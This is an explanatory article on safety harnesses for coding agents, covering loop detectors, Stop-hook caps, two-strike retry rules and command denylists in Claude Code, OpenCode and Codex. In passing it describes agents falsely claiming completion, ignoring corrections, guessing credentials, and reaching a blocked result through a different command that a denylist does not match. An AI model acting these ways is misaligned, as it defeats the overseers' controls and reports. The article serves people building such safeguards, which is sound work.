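| 2 | list the folder | 1 | runs it |
| 3 | read `config.json` | 2 | runs it; file not found |
| 4 | run `npm test` | 1 | runs it |
| 5 | read `config.json` | 3 | skips it and adds a warning |
| 6 | read `config.json` | 4 | pauses and asks the user |

If the user chooses Allow, the harness permits the call once and then turns the detector back on. If the user chooses Break, it adds a message with guidance and resets the loop. Bui includes the second stage because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt in execution. This also applies to unattended runs, but nobody is there to answer the question, so the harness should probably end the run instead.

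The identical calls don't have to be consecutive, so the detector also catches an agent that cycles through several different calls. In a cycle of *L* calls, the first call occurs for the third time at position 2*L* + 1. All three occurrences fall within the last 20 calls only if 2*L* + 1 ≤ 20, so the detector catches cycles of up to nine calls. In a cycle of ten, the first occurrence of each call has left the record by the time the third is added, so the detector never triggers.

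Bui's prose is a better guide for copying the detector than the accompanying pseudocode, which leaves out the warning and goes straight to the pause. The pseudocode also tests the highest count anywhere in the record, so taken literally, it would keep pausing on unrelated calls until the old repeats dropped out.

### False alarms and missed loops

OpenDev's rule stops some useful repetition. An agent waiting for a ten-minute build may check its status every minute with the same call, and the harness would skip the third check. Even more commonly, an agent edits a file and reruns `npm test`. If it does this three times, the third test call triggers the rule even if every edit fixed something, because the three identical calls fall well within the 20-call record.

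It also misses stuck agents whose calls vary. A one-character difference in the arguments changes the fingerprint, so an agent can read overlapping parts of the same file for an hour without making the same call twice.

Other detectors trade off these errors differently. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive calls with the same tool name and byte-identical arguments, and adds a reminder to the context at the fifth. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of loops in long runs, defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and returns the same result, and therefore adds no new information. One agent in the study was counting clusters of servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, and got the same coordinates each time.

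The table applies the three rules to some typical sequences and gives the call at which each rule first triggers.

| Sequence | Third identical call in 20 | Fifth identical call in a row | Same call and same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| one failing call, repeated | 3rd | 5th | 2nd |
| two calls in alternation, results unchanged | 5th | never | 3rd |
| edit, test, edit, test, with different failures each time | 6th (false alarm) | never | never |
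| status checks, with progress increasing | 3rd (false alarm) | 5th (false alarm) | never |
| status checks, all returning "still running" | 3rd (false alarm) | 5th (false alarm) | 2nd (false alarm) |
| slightly different reads of one file | never | never | never |

Comparing results removes most of the false alarms, but it can miss a loop when the tools' output varies. Test programs often print how long they took, which makes two identical failures look different. *DeLoop*'s method normalizes the formatting of a call but not its result, so a harness using it would need to strip times and similar details from the results first.

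No rule in the table can distinguish a slow build from a stuck one when the status message never changes. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work, avoids the problem by exempting commands whose output varies with time, along with test reruns and deliberate batch work. It counts a repeated call as a defect only if nothing substantive has changed in between. A simple version for a live harness would reset the repeat count whenever the agent changes a file. For polling, a better solution is to remove the need for repeated calls. Claude Code can run a long command in the background and wake the agent when it finishes, as Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes.

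Thresholds also differ a lot between products. The open-source coding agent Crush added a detector in a change titled *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*. It looks at the last 10 steps and triggers when more than five are identical, so it misses an agent that alternates between two calls, because each call appears exactly five times. OpenClaw, another open-source agent program, added its detector in *feat: add configurable tool loop detection*, with a first warning at 10 repeats and a critical level at 20. The feature was off by default. It also has separate checks for alternating calls and for polling without progress. High thresholds like these cause fewer false alarms but waste more turns.

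OpenClaw also runs a guard after compaction. The shortened context may omit that the agent had already tried a call several times. The guard monitors the next few attempts and raises an error if the agent keeps making identical calls.

Some developers prefer no detector, or a very simple one. According to comments in *loop_guard.rs*, a file in another open-source agent, Koda, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model". These comments are undated, come from a competitor, and describe products that change every week. Koda itself sends feedback after consecutive identical calls and stops the run if it detects them a second time.

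#### Asking a second model

Catching a stuck agent whose calls vary requires some judgement about progress, and a few systems use a model to make it. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost-control system for coding agents, a fixed rule first flags a suspicious stretch. A model then receives a digest of the last 24 actions, with commands, file names and error types but no file contents, and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. *CANDID* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents that operate a computer's screen. Its rule is deliberately oversensitive, because a model must confirm that the agent is stuck before the system intervenes. During recovery, the agent may not declare the task done, so it can't escape the loop by falsely claiming to have finished.

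Gemini CLI uses its model-based check only on long runs. A proposed change moves the first check from turn 30 to turn 40, makes later checks less frequent, and adds explicit exceptions for batch work and edits across many files. This suggests that false alarms were a problem there too.

A detector that relies on a model's judgment isn't a hard limit, because the model can be wrong. It also misses any loop that its trigger misses. In *TokenEconomizer*, the second model only checks runs that the first rule flags.

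#### Do the interventions work?

There is little evidence on what happens after a detector triggers. *RADAgent* (2026) gives one count, from an agent that runs genetics pipelines and doesn't write software. A message telling the model to stop repeating a call and summarise its work appeared 14 times and ended the loop 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached its cap on calls. All 14 cases came from six sessions, so the 86% success rate is only a rough estimate. The paper also reports a controlled comparison, but it used two scripted stand-ins for the model, one that always responded to the message and one that never did. The comparison therefore tests the harness code and doesn't show how real models respond.

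*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a detector that needs no model calls of its own. When it finds a pattern such as the same command producing the same failure, the harness tells the model to take a different action. The detector keeps running afterwards, so it can intervene again if the agent returns to the failed approach. It uses so few resources that even a modest success rate would justify it.

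The larger gains reported for loop detection usually include the effects of other changes. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, reports that LangChain raised a coding agent's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8 to 66.5 by making four changes to the harness and none to the model. One of the four was detecting repeated commands, but the slides attribute the largest part of the gain to another, which required the agent to run its work before declaring it finished.

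A detector should therefore have a step limit behind it. Both of the loops that *RADAgent*'s message failed to end would otherwise have continued.

### When a completion check causes the loop

Some loops come from a rule meant to improve the agent's work. A completion check is a program that runs when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if something is missing, such as a passing test. In Claude Code, this is a Stop hook. If the hook blocks, the harness gives the model the reason and calls it again, so the loop continues where it would normally end.

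If the check is faulty, the agent may never be able to satisfy it. In *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem*, Mensch describes this happening at the company OneOnMe. A hook might read a file while the agent was still writing it, or compare two files' timestamps in the wrong order, and then block every attempt to finish. The team had collected three instructions for getting out of this state in the agent's project notes. A person watching the session could step in, but an overnight run had no way to end.

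Claude Code now caps this loop. According to Anthropic, once Stop hooks have kept the agent going eight times in a row, the harness overrides the next block and lets the agent finish. Anthropic's release notes place the fix in version 2.1.143, not 2.1.147 as Mensch says, and the official changelog dates version 2.1.143 to May 15, 2026. Users can raise the cap with an environment variable, but Mensch advises against it, arguing that almost no legitimate workflow needs more than eight blocks in a row.

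The cap applies only to a model that keeps answering in text without calling a tool, because each tool call returns the count to zero. Suppose a hook requires all tests to pass, and one test can't pass on the agent's computer. The agent tries to finish, the hook blocks it, the agent runs the tests again, and the count starts over. This can go on indefinitely, so Mensch's conclusion that the agent "always gets to end its turn" is too strong.

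In Claude Code's print mode, a turn limit or dollar cap would end this loop. Those limits don't apply in an interactive session, so the hook needs its own. Claude Code passes the hook a value showing whether the agent is still working because of an earlier block. The simplest safe hook lets the agent finish if it is, which allows one extra attempt. To allow more, the hook can keep a count in a file.

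When the check is right and the agent can't meet it, the override lets the agent finish with the tests still failing. A script that publishes the agent's work afterwards should run the tests itself, and not assume that a finished run passed them.

The same applies to Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Anthropic added four days before the cap. The user states a condition in plain words, and a built-in Stop hook keeps the agent working until a model judges that the condition holds. An impossible goal produces the same loop as a faulty script. Other developers have removed such a cap. According to a commit message that appears to come from OpenAI's Codex, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, Stop hooks could previously block only once in a row and can now "loop forever if they'd like to".

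Hooks can loop even without the model. Claude Code can run a hook script whenever a particular file changes, for example to tidy the file's line endings. If the script rewrites the file even when there is nothing to tidy, each rewrite counts as a change and starts the script again. The agent takes no turns and makes no tool calls in this loop, so neither a step limit nor a repetition detector would stop it. Anthropic's example script avoids the loop by exiting without touching the file if no line endings need fixing.

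## Retry limits and two-strike rules

Suppose an agent edits a function, runs the tests, sees a failure and tries a different edit. A repetition detector that tolerates test reruns will let this continue for as long as the edits differ. A retry limit catches it by counting failed attempts instead of identical calls. Under a two-strike rule, the second failure of the same kind forces a stop, a new approach or a question to the user. (Some harnesses also count refused actions, which is a separate limit.)

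### What counts as a strike

A strike is one failed attempt at a repair, where an attempt is an edit followed by a check of the edited code. Rerunning the tests without an edit does not count as a new attempt, and an error message from before the edit does not show whether the edited code works.

It is hard to decide when two failures are the same. Matching the full error text is too strict, because line numbers shift whenever the agent adds a line. Matching the type of error has problems too. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a study of repeated repair on short programming problems, describes a model that went from a type error to an assertion error, back to a type error and then to a correct program. A rule triggered by the same error type twice in a row would have let that run continue, while a two-strike rule that counts failures of the same test would have stopped it before it succeeded.

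A passing check normally resets the failure count. If fixing test A breaks test B and fixing B breaks A again, the agent can loop without reaching the limit, because each test passes often enough to reset its own counter. Comparing each result with the best one so far catches this loop.

The developer also has to choose what happens at the limit:

- **Stop.** The harness ends the run, with the same half-finished edits that a step limit can leave.
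- **New approach.** *Blueprint2Code*, a code-generation system, allows five debugging attempts and then starts again from its next-best plan. *HerAgent* (2026), which sets up software environments in stages, picks an earlier stage as the suspected cause, restores a checkpoint from before it and resumes the repair there.
- **Fresh start.** The harness removes the failed attempts from the context and gives the model the original task again.
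- **Question.** The agent hands the problem to the user.

Asking a human is the best choice when the obstacle is outside the code. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repair tasks with a broken environment, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. On faults that needed outside help, the agents had seen enough to recognise the problem after about 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. Adding a tool for asking a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. Unsafe requests, such as guessing credentials, fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%. However, 35.7% of the help requests gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, so the harness should attach the edits and test results automatically.

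### An enforced rule and a rule in the prompt

This version treats two failures as the same if neither edit improved on the best test result so far:

```
best = number of tests failing at the start
strikes = 0
after each full test run that follows an edit:
    failing = number of tests failing now
    if failing < best:
        best = failing
        strikes = 0
    otherwise:
        strikes = strikes + 1
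    if failing = 0:
        stop counting
    if strikes = 2:
        refuse further edits
        ask the user, attaching the errors and both failed edits
```

Here it is on a run that starts with three failing tests:

| Edit | Tests failing afterwards | Fewest so far | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2, so the harness stops the edits |

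With *n* tests failing at the start, the rule permits at most 2*n* counted test runs, because each improvement can come after at most one strike. This bound assumes that the set of tests stays the same, that the tests give consistent results, and that the agent cannot weaken them. The rule counts only test runs that follow an edit, so the agent still needs a step limit as well.

Most published strike rules exist only as text. *The 3-Strike Fallback Protocol*, a chapter of an online course updated in May 2026, has the user paste a rule into an instruction file. On the first failure, the agent should diagnose and fix the error. On the second, it must switch to a different approach, such as another library or a workaround. On the third, it should question the requirements or the architecture. After three failures, the rule tells the agent to "forcibly stop all your self-correction attempts",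 write up what it tried and hand over to the user.

This protocol is mostly sensible as a description of good debugging. As a limit, it has the usual weakness of a prompt rule, because the model has to recognise that an error is "very similar" to an earlier one, keep count and then obey, and nothing prevents a fourth attempt. The course's claim that the protocol can "ensure" a useful report after three failures is too strong. *Wink* (2026), a study of correcting coding agents that go astray, gives some idea of how such instructions fail. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the most common reason (37%) was that the agent ignored the correction. Telling an agent to find a workaround after its second failure is also bad advice when the failure is an access restriction.

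Some users combine the two forms. A forum post, *How to Stop AI Agent Infinite Loops*, pairs an instruction to halt after two near-identical messages with a configuration setting that supposedly ends the session after three consecutive automatic turns. The post doesn't show the setting working.

The two-strike rule in Anthropic's *Best practices* is for the user, who should clear the context after two failed corrections of the same problem and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. (Elsewhere the page says "more than twice".) Anthropic says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" outperforms a long one full of corrections. The page gives no measurements, and the advice changes both the history and the prompt, so any improvement could come from either.

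### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, made an early attempt to derive a retry limit from data. They gave 18 models the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions with tests. Each model wrote a first version and then had up to five attempts to repair it. They fitted the results with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, meaning the share of the remaining problems that it solves. E₀ is the share solved by the first version, and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is

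t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For Devstral, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, λ is 0.6438. An 80% loss therefore takes ln(5) / 0.6438 = 2.5 attempts, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to 3. Devstral's first versions of the code solved 138 problems and left 26 unsolved. The fitted curve predicts that the five repair attempts would solve 44%, 23%, 12%, 6% and 3% of the problems remaining at each point, or about 17 in total, and Devstral did solve 17 more.

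For 11 of the 17 models with a fitted curve, the 80% loss comes by the third attempt. The same curve can appear when the model doesn't change at all, so it doesn't prove that failed attempts clutter the context and make the model worse.

### Harder tasks or a stale context

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 tasks, a model succeeds with probability 0.8 per try on half of them and 0.1 on the other half. Each try is independent, and no history builds up between tries.

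| Try | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Solved on this try | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 45% |
| 2 | 200 | 900 | 250 | 23% |
| 3 | 40 | 810 | 113 | 13% |

The success rate falls because the easy tasks leave the pool. An exponential curve through these three rates has a λ of about 0.6, close to Devstral's.

This is a selection effect, and it affects what a strike should trigger. Clearing the context should help if it has gone stale. But if the remaining tasks are hard for this model, clearing it won't help, and the harness should pass the task to a stronger model or a person.

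Real tasks do seem to divide in this way. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of agents working on software issues, often with several runs on the same issue. They measured how strongly results cluster by task, on a scale where 1 means that every attempt at a task ends the same way. The figure was between 0.71 and 0.82 for all four combinations of model and harness.

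In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs five times each. Of these, 63 were never fixed and 17 were fixed every time. If every retry had the same chance of success (the average was about 36%), only about 19 would have failed all five retries and about one would have succeeded in all five.

#### What the fresh-start comparison adds

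Adnan and Kuhn also tested nine models with a fresh start partway through. Each model still had six attempts in total, but at the 50% or 80% threshold the harness cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. All nine models solved more problems with a restart at the 80% threshold, and seven did with a restart at the 50% threshold. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% without a restart to 81.7% with one of the restarts and 82.3% with the other. Devstral solved one more problem with the later restart, which raised its score from 94.5% to 95.1%, and one fewer with the earlier restart.

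Selection alone can't explain this. If success depended only on the task, restarting within the same number of attempts would make no difference on average. The small gains could be noise, but the gains of 10 problems for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 15 for Llama at the 80% threshold are less likely to be.

Restarts may also help for a reason other than clearing a stale context. They change the job from repairing a function to writing one, and a model may be better at writing a ten-line function than at fixing one, even on the first retry. Comparing a restart at the threshold with a restart after every failure would help separate the two explanations. If restarting every time worked just as well, we wouldn't need to assume that the context decays.

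HumanEval also understates how much an agent loses by restarting. Each program is a single function, so a fresh start discards very little, whereas in a large project the agent loses everything it has learned about the code. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the 18, solved everything within about two attempts, so its results showed no decay to model. Current models would leave even less to measure on these problems.

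### Fresh starts in larger projects

Newer experiments give mixed results on whether to remove the failed history. Ye and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. Every retry started from the original files, with a prompt that either left out the first attempt or included some record of it. With GPT-5.4 mini, retries fixed 29.8% of the failures with no record, 39.2% with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, and 37.0% with a lesson written by the model. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the transcript may not help, but there was no sign that it made fixes less likely. Retries that had seen the earlier test results did break other tests more often, though this finding came from a later analysis that the researchers had not planned.

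In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested retries on short programs that control a simulated robot arm, and found that starting afresh worked far better than editing the failed program. They gave a small Qwen model up to five retries on 252 failures. It succeeded in 85.3% of cases when it wrote a new program with brief guidance, but in 21.4% when it also saw the failed program and had to edit it. The two conditions also used different instructions, so seeing the failed program may not explain the whole gap. Plain retries without guidance succeeded in 68.3% of cases, and guidance taken from other failures on the same task worked as well as guidance chosen for the current one. These results support the half of Anthropic's advice about writing a better prompt, and suggest putting the guidance in the first prompt.

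An agent loses more by restarting when it has built up useful knowledge. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a repair round in a new conversation whenever an earlier request had left tests failing. The share of working features that later broke rose for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points. According to the paper, this was because the agent had to rediscover the earlier work before it could fix it.

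Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate restarting after 20,000 tokens, with one token limit covering all attempts. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 configurations. In one setting with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% for restarting. The simulated restarts came before it was clear whether the run would fail, so the result doesn't rule out restarting after two failed test runs, but it does show that repeating the exploration uses many tokens. The same paper cites an earlier system whose solve rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when it restarted with its previous edits, but only to 66.8% when it restarted from nothing. A sensible compromise is to clear the conversation but keep a short record of what failed and any edits that passed their tests.

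The strike count should be stored outside the agent's context. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that removing a failed exchange from the history could expose a failure to stop. If a fresh start also resets the count, the agent can repeat the cycle of two failures and a restart indefinitely.

### When another revision breaks working code

A retry rule also needs to stop the agent when there is nothing left to repair. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model revise its code three times on each of 30 HumanEval repair tasks, even if the code was already correct. When the model was given up-to-date test output, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the end, 16.0% of the runs had produced a correct fix and then lost it.

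They also derive when another revision does more harm than good. Let α be the chance that a revision fixes wrong code, β the chance that it breaks correct code, and *q* the chance that the code is correct now. The expected change in correctness is

(1 − q)α − qβ

which is negative when *q* is greater than α / (α + β). In a related experiment, the same model fixed 113 of 135 wrong programs and broke 5 of 135 correct ones when it had current test output. On those figures, another revision does harm on average once the code is more than 96% likely to be correct. Failing tests put *q* far below that, and a thorough set of passing tests may put it above. The agent should therefore stop revising when good tests pass.

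Old test output makes models more likely to break correct code. A larger Qwen model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received a failure report from an earlier version of the code, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one case, an old report led the smaller model to restore a bug that an earlier revision had fixed.

Gao and colleagues propose a contract that a harness can enforce. Each test result carries a hash of the code and of the tests that produced it, and the harness rejects the result if the code has changed since. The model must return one of three typed actions (keep the code, patch it or escalate), so a reply without a usable patch can't overwrite anything. The harness also keeps the last version that passed. Under a two-strike rule, a failure would count only if it came from the current code and followed an actual patch.

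They tested a version of these guards in 540 new runs. They ran each of 27 tasks from one correct and one wrong starting program, with the guards on and off, and repeated each combination five times. Every run allowed three steps. With the guards on, the harness also accepted a patch only if it passed an additional set of tests.

| Outcome | Guards off | Guards on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
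| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs that ended with an accepted, correct program | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The guards prevented all the observed damage but also blocked some useful repairs. All 13 broken programs came from three tasks, so the reduction in damage is not statistically significant. The share of correct completions fell by 3.0 percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of at most 5 points, and the policy missed that target because the plausible range extends to a loss of 8.5.

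Both arms of this comparison had the same token budget, so a blog post for Codex users, also called *Looping Is Not Reliability*, is wrong to describe it as a test of token budgets. The post recommends a limit of three revisions per file and puts it in AGENTS.md, where it is only a prompt rule.

A later experiment in the paper tests revision limits of 1, 3, 5 and 8 on 24 real bugs. The limit made no detectable difference, but agents rarely made enough revisions to reach it, and only 25 of 576 runs ended in a correct, accepted fix. The best limit for larger projects is still unknown.

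### When two is a sensible number

The selection example provides the best argument for a limit of two tries. Half the tasks are hard at the start, but of the 850 that remain after two failures, 810 are hard, or 95%. Two failures are strong evidence that the agent lacks something it needs, even if nothing is wrong with its context. This depends on a wide gap between easy and hard tasks, which the clustering in real runs makes plausible.

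Most measurements of repair loops show that later attempts add little. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran six repair workflows with three inexpensive models and allowed up to ten repair steps. They conclude that the first three or four steps bring most of the gain. Compounding their average gains per step gives a rough estimate of what is lost by stopping after two. In five of the six workflows, steps three to ten raised the number of completed tasks by only about 1% to 6%. In the sixth, where a model wrote tests for Java code, they raised it by about 40%. A team should make the same calculation from its own logs, because the workflow affected how the gains changed from step to step more than the model did.

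A low success rate within two attempts does not by itself justify allowing more. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within the two revisions allowed. The agents may have needed a third revision, or most of those stages may have been beyond them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) supports the second explanation for agents that have settled on a wrong diagnosis, since further repairs then rarely help. Yet only 18% of the failed runs in that study ended soon after the error became unrecoverable. After two failed attempts, a new diagnosis is probably more useful than a third edit based on the old one.

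A two-strike limit is too low for temporary faults, such as a dropped connection. Chen and colleagues tested a fault that cleared after exactly two failed calls. A rule that gave up on the second failure would have ended every run just before the fault cleared. In a follow-up, their harness made up to two automatic retries, after waits of one and two seconds, and all 102 runs recovered. Agents without automatic retries also recovered every time, so the retries brought no gain there. The harness retried only a short list of harmless queries. For anything else, it checked whether the connection was back and left the next step to the agent, which avoids making the same change twice.

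Some repairs also need more than two tries. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, one small model failed three times on a problem and then solved it, while no model solved certain other problems within four repair rounds. Nothing in the first two failures reliably distinguishes these cases. The limit should therefore depend on how long another attempt takes and what damage it could do. If the tests are quick and the files are in a separate working copy, an overnight run can allow four or five attempts, with a new approach after the second. If an attempt could itself do damage, such as by changing a live database, the harness should ask the user after the first failure.

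## Forbidden-command lists

Asking the user after one failure is too late if the first attempt wipes the database. A forbidden-command list, or denylist, can stop that attempt before it runs. The harness blocks any command that matches a pattern on the list. In Claude Code, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` blocks commands that start with `rm`, the standard program for deleting files. Bash is the program that interprets shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

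Besides the forbidden-command list, harnesses usually keep an allowlist of patterns for commands that may run without approval and an ask list of patterns for commands that need approval every time. The protection depends mostly on the order in which the harness checks the lists and on what it does with a command that matches none of them.

### One command through Claude Code's rules

Here is a small rule set in the format of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*:

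```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and requests this line as a single tool call:

```
timeout 60 npm test && git commit -am "Fix login" && git push origin main
```

It runs the tests for at most 60 seconds, records the change in Git and uploads it to the shared copy of the project. The `&&` sign means that each part runs only if the part before it succeeded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles the line as follows:

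1. It splits the line into separate commands, here three. It also finds commands nested inside other structures, such as a loop.
2. It strips known wrappers, which are programs that run another command in some special way. `timeout` is one, so the first part becomes `npm test`.
3. It tests the deny rules. If any part matched, Claude Code would refuse the whole call. None does.
4. It tests the ask rules. The push matches, so Claude Code asks the user before running anything.
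5. The allow rules matter only if no deny or ask rule has matched. Every part must then match an allow rule or belong to a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, which lists files.

Without the ask rule, this call would still prompt for approval in Manual mode, because no allow rule covers the push. If the agent had appended `rm -rf build`, the third step would have blocked the whole line, including the tests and the commit. The agent would then have to resend the permitted commands without it.

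Claude Code applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules when a command begins by setting environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. A deny rule matches whatever variables come first, but an allow rule matches only if they are on a short list of safe ones. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval and doesn't treat the command as read-only.

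### Exceptions and rule order

Docker is a program for running software in isolated containers. A user who distrusts the agent with it, but doesn't mind the agent listing the containers with `docker ps`, might write:

```json
"deny":  ["Bash(docker *)"],
"allow": ["Bash(docker ps *)"]
```

In Claude Code, an allow rule for `docker ps` can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. The tool checks deny rules first, so it refuses the call without reaching the allow rule. A broad ask rule overrides a narrow allow rule in the same way.

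The user can get the intended result by deleting the deny rule. In Manual mode, `docker ps` then runs without a prompt, and other Docker commands prompt the user for approval, except some that only read information. The user could instead deny each dangerous Docker operation by name, but this works only if they think of all of them.

The rigid order helps when rules come from several places. Claude Code combines the user's own rules with those of the project and the organisation, and a denial from any of them stands. A project downloaded from a stranger can therefore add prohibitions but can't cancel the user's. Anthropic documents one exception. On a machine without an organisation's managed settings or login, a mod (an extension that users can install to run inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

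The open-source agent OpenCode works differently. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a single ordered list in which the last matching rule decides:

```json
"permissions": [
  { "action": "shell", "resource": "docker *",    "effect": "deny" },
  { "action": "shell", "resource": "docker ps *", "effect": "allow" }
]
```

Here the exception works, because the narrow rule comes after the broad one. If the user swaps the two lines, it stops working.

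| Request | Claude Code | OpenCode, exception last | OpenCode, exception first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docker ps` | refused | runs | refused |
| `docker volume prune` (deletes unused storage) | refused | refused | refused |
| both, joined by `&&` | refused | refused | refused |

The last row is the same everywhere because OpenCode also splits a compound command, and a denial of any part denies the whole.

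In OpenCode, later rules override earlier ones, which makes exceptions easy to write but also makes it easy to lift a ban by mistake. A broad allow rule at the bottom of the list cancels every prohibition above it, and an agent's own rules can cancel the global ones because they come later. For bans that must survive such edits, OpenCode has a separate layer called policies. A policy takes effect after all the ordinary rules and can turn permission into refusal, but never the reverse. An organisation can use one to block a command that a project's own rules allow.

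Codex handles exceptions the same way as Claude Code. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that when several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. Codex compares each rule word by word with the start of the command's argument list. Its rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox, so the operating system still restricts everything else.

The most useful feature of Codex's rules is a built-in test. A rule can list example commands that it should match and others that it shouldn't. Codex checks these when it loads the file and gives an error at startup if the pattern gets one wrong. The test can't catch commands that the rule's writer never thought of.

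Codex splits simple chains of commands and checks each command against the rules, but it treats a more complex script as one invocation. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules because one harmless command can't get the whole script approved. The approach is less cautious with forbidden commands, because a rule against a command may not match a complex script that contains it, and Codex then has to rely on the sandbox.

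### Text and effect

All of these rules compare text, so they treat identical commands alike even when their effects differ. `rm -rf build` usually deletes files that the next build will recreate, but it destroys work if somebody keeps the only copy of a finished release in that folder. `git push origin main` only uploads a change in some projects, but in others it also starts an automatic release to customers.

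Different command texts can also have the same effect. A user can usually start a program in more than one way, several programs can do the same job, and a script's name is a poor guide to its contents. A deny rule stops only the commands whose text matches it. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 public denylists and found that 69.0% to 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they targeted, partly because the people who wrote the lists had left out commands that also have harmless uses.

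A denylist is still worth having against accidents. An agent that has misjudged which folder to delete will probably write the deletion command in its ordinary form, and a rule for that form will stop it. The rule is much weaker against an agent following instructions that an attacker planted in a file. It is also weaker against a well-meaning agent that has just had a command blocked, since it may look for another way to finish the job.

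Rules about a command's arguments are particularly unreliable. To limit the agent's downloads to one website, a user might write a rule containing the name of a download program and the site's address. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because the same request can take many forms. It suggests denying the download programs in the shell and permitting the chosen site through Claude Code's web tool, which checks the host name in each request. If the restriction must hold, Anthropic says the sandbox should also limit network access.

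Some checks come closer to testing what a command does. A shell command can send its output to a file, replacing whatever was there. Claude Code checks the destination against its rules for editing files, so permission to run `git commit` doesn't by itself include permission to overwrite a file with the command's output. This check still predicts an effect from the command's text, and it is theoretically impossible for any check to predict every program's effects correctly.

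### Fail-safe defaults

A denylist permits any command that isn't on it, while an allowlist blocks unlisted commands or requires approval for them. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended the allowlist approach under the name "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system denies access unless a rule grants it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

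The best argument for allowlists over denylists is that mistakes in them are more likely to be found and fixed. If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the agent's work stops and somebody soon notices. A denylist that omits a dangerous command appears to work until an agent uses that command, possibly after months of normal use. The argument applies strongly to the shell, because an ordinary computer has far more programs than anyone writing a rule file will review.

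The choice looks like this for commands on neither list:

| Policy for unlisted commands | A harmless command | A dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| permit (denylist) | runs | runs |
| ask | waits for approval | waits for approval |
| refuse (strict allowlist) | blocked | blocked |

The safer policies cause lost or delayed work, which adds up quickly over a long run. Suppose an agent issues 60 commands in a run and an allowlist covers 95% of the commands it uses. On average, three will be unlisted. If each command is independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. With 99.5% coverage, it is still 26%. Agents repeat many of their commands, so real interruptions are probably fewer, but a nearly complete allowlist can still halt a good share of overnight runs.

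A denylist interrupts work less often than an allowlist, because it blocks legitimate commands only when a rule is too broad. This convenience is why people still use denylists fifty years after Saltzer and Schroeder advised against them.

Either policy can apply to the same rule file, depending on the product's settings. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running an unlisted command, unless the command is in the read-only set. Whether a person or an automated reviewer answers is a separate choice. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the command instead, which makes the file a strict allowlist apart from the read-only commands.

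By default, OpenCode allows every action without asking, except reading the `.env` files in which projects often store passwords. It is set to ask when no rule matches, but this fallback has no effect in a standard installation because every agent starts with a rule that allows all actions. A user who adds only deny rules therefore has a denylist. To get an allowlist, the user must first add a rule that denies or asks about all shell commands, and then list the exceptions after it.

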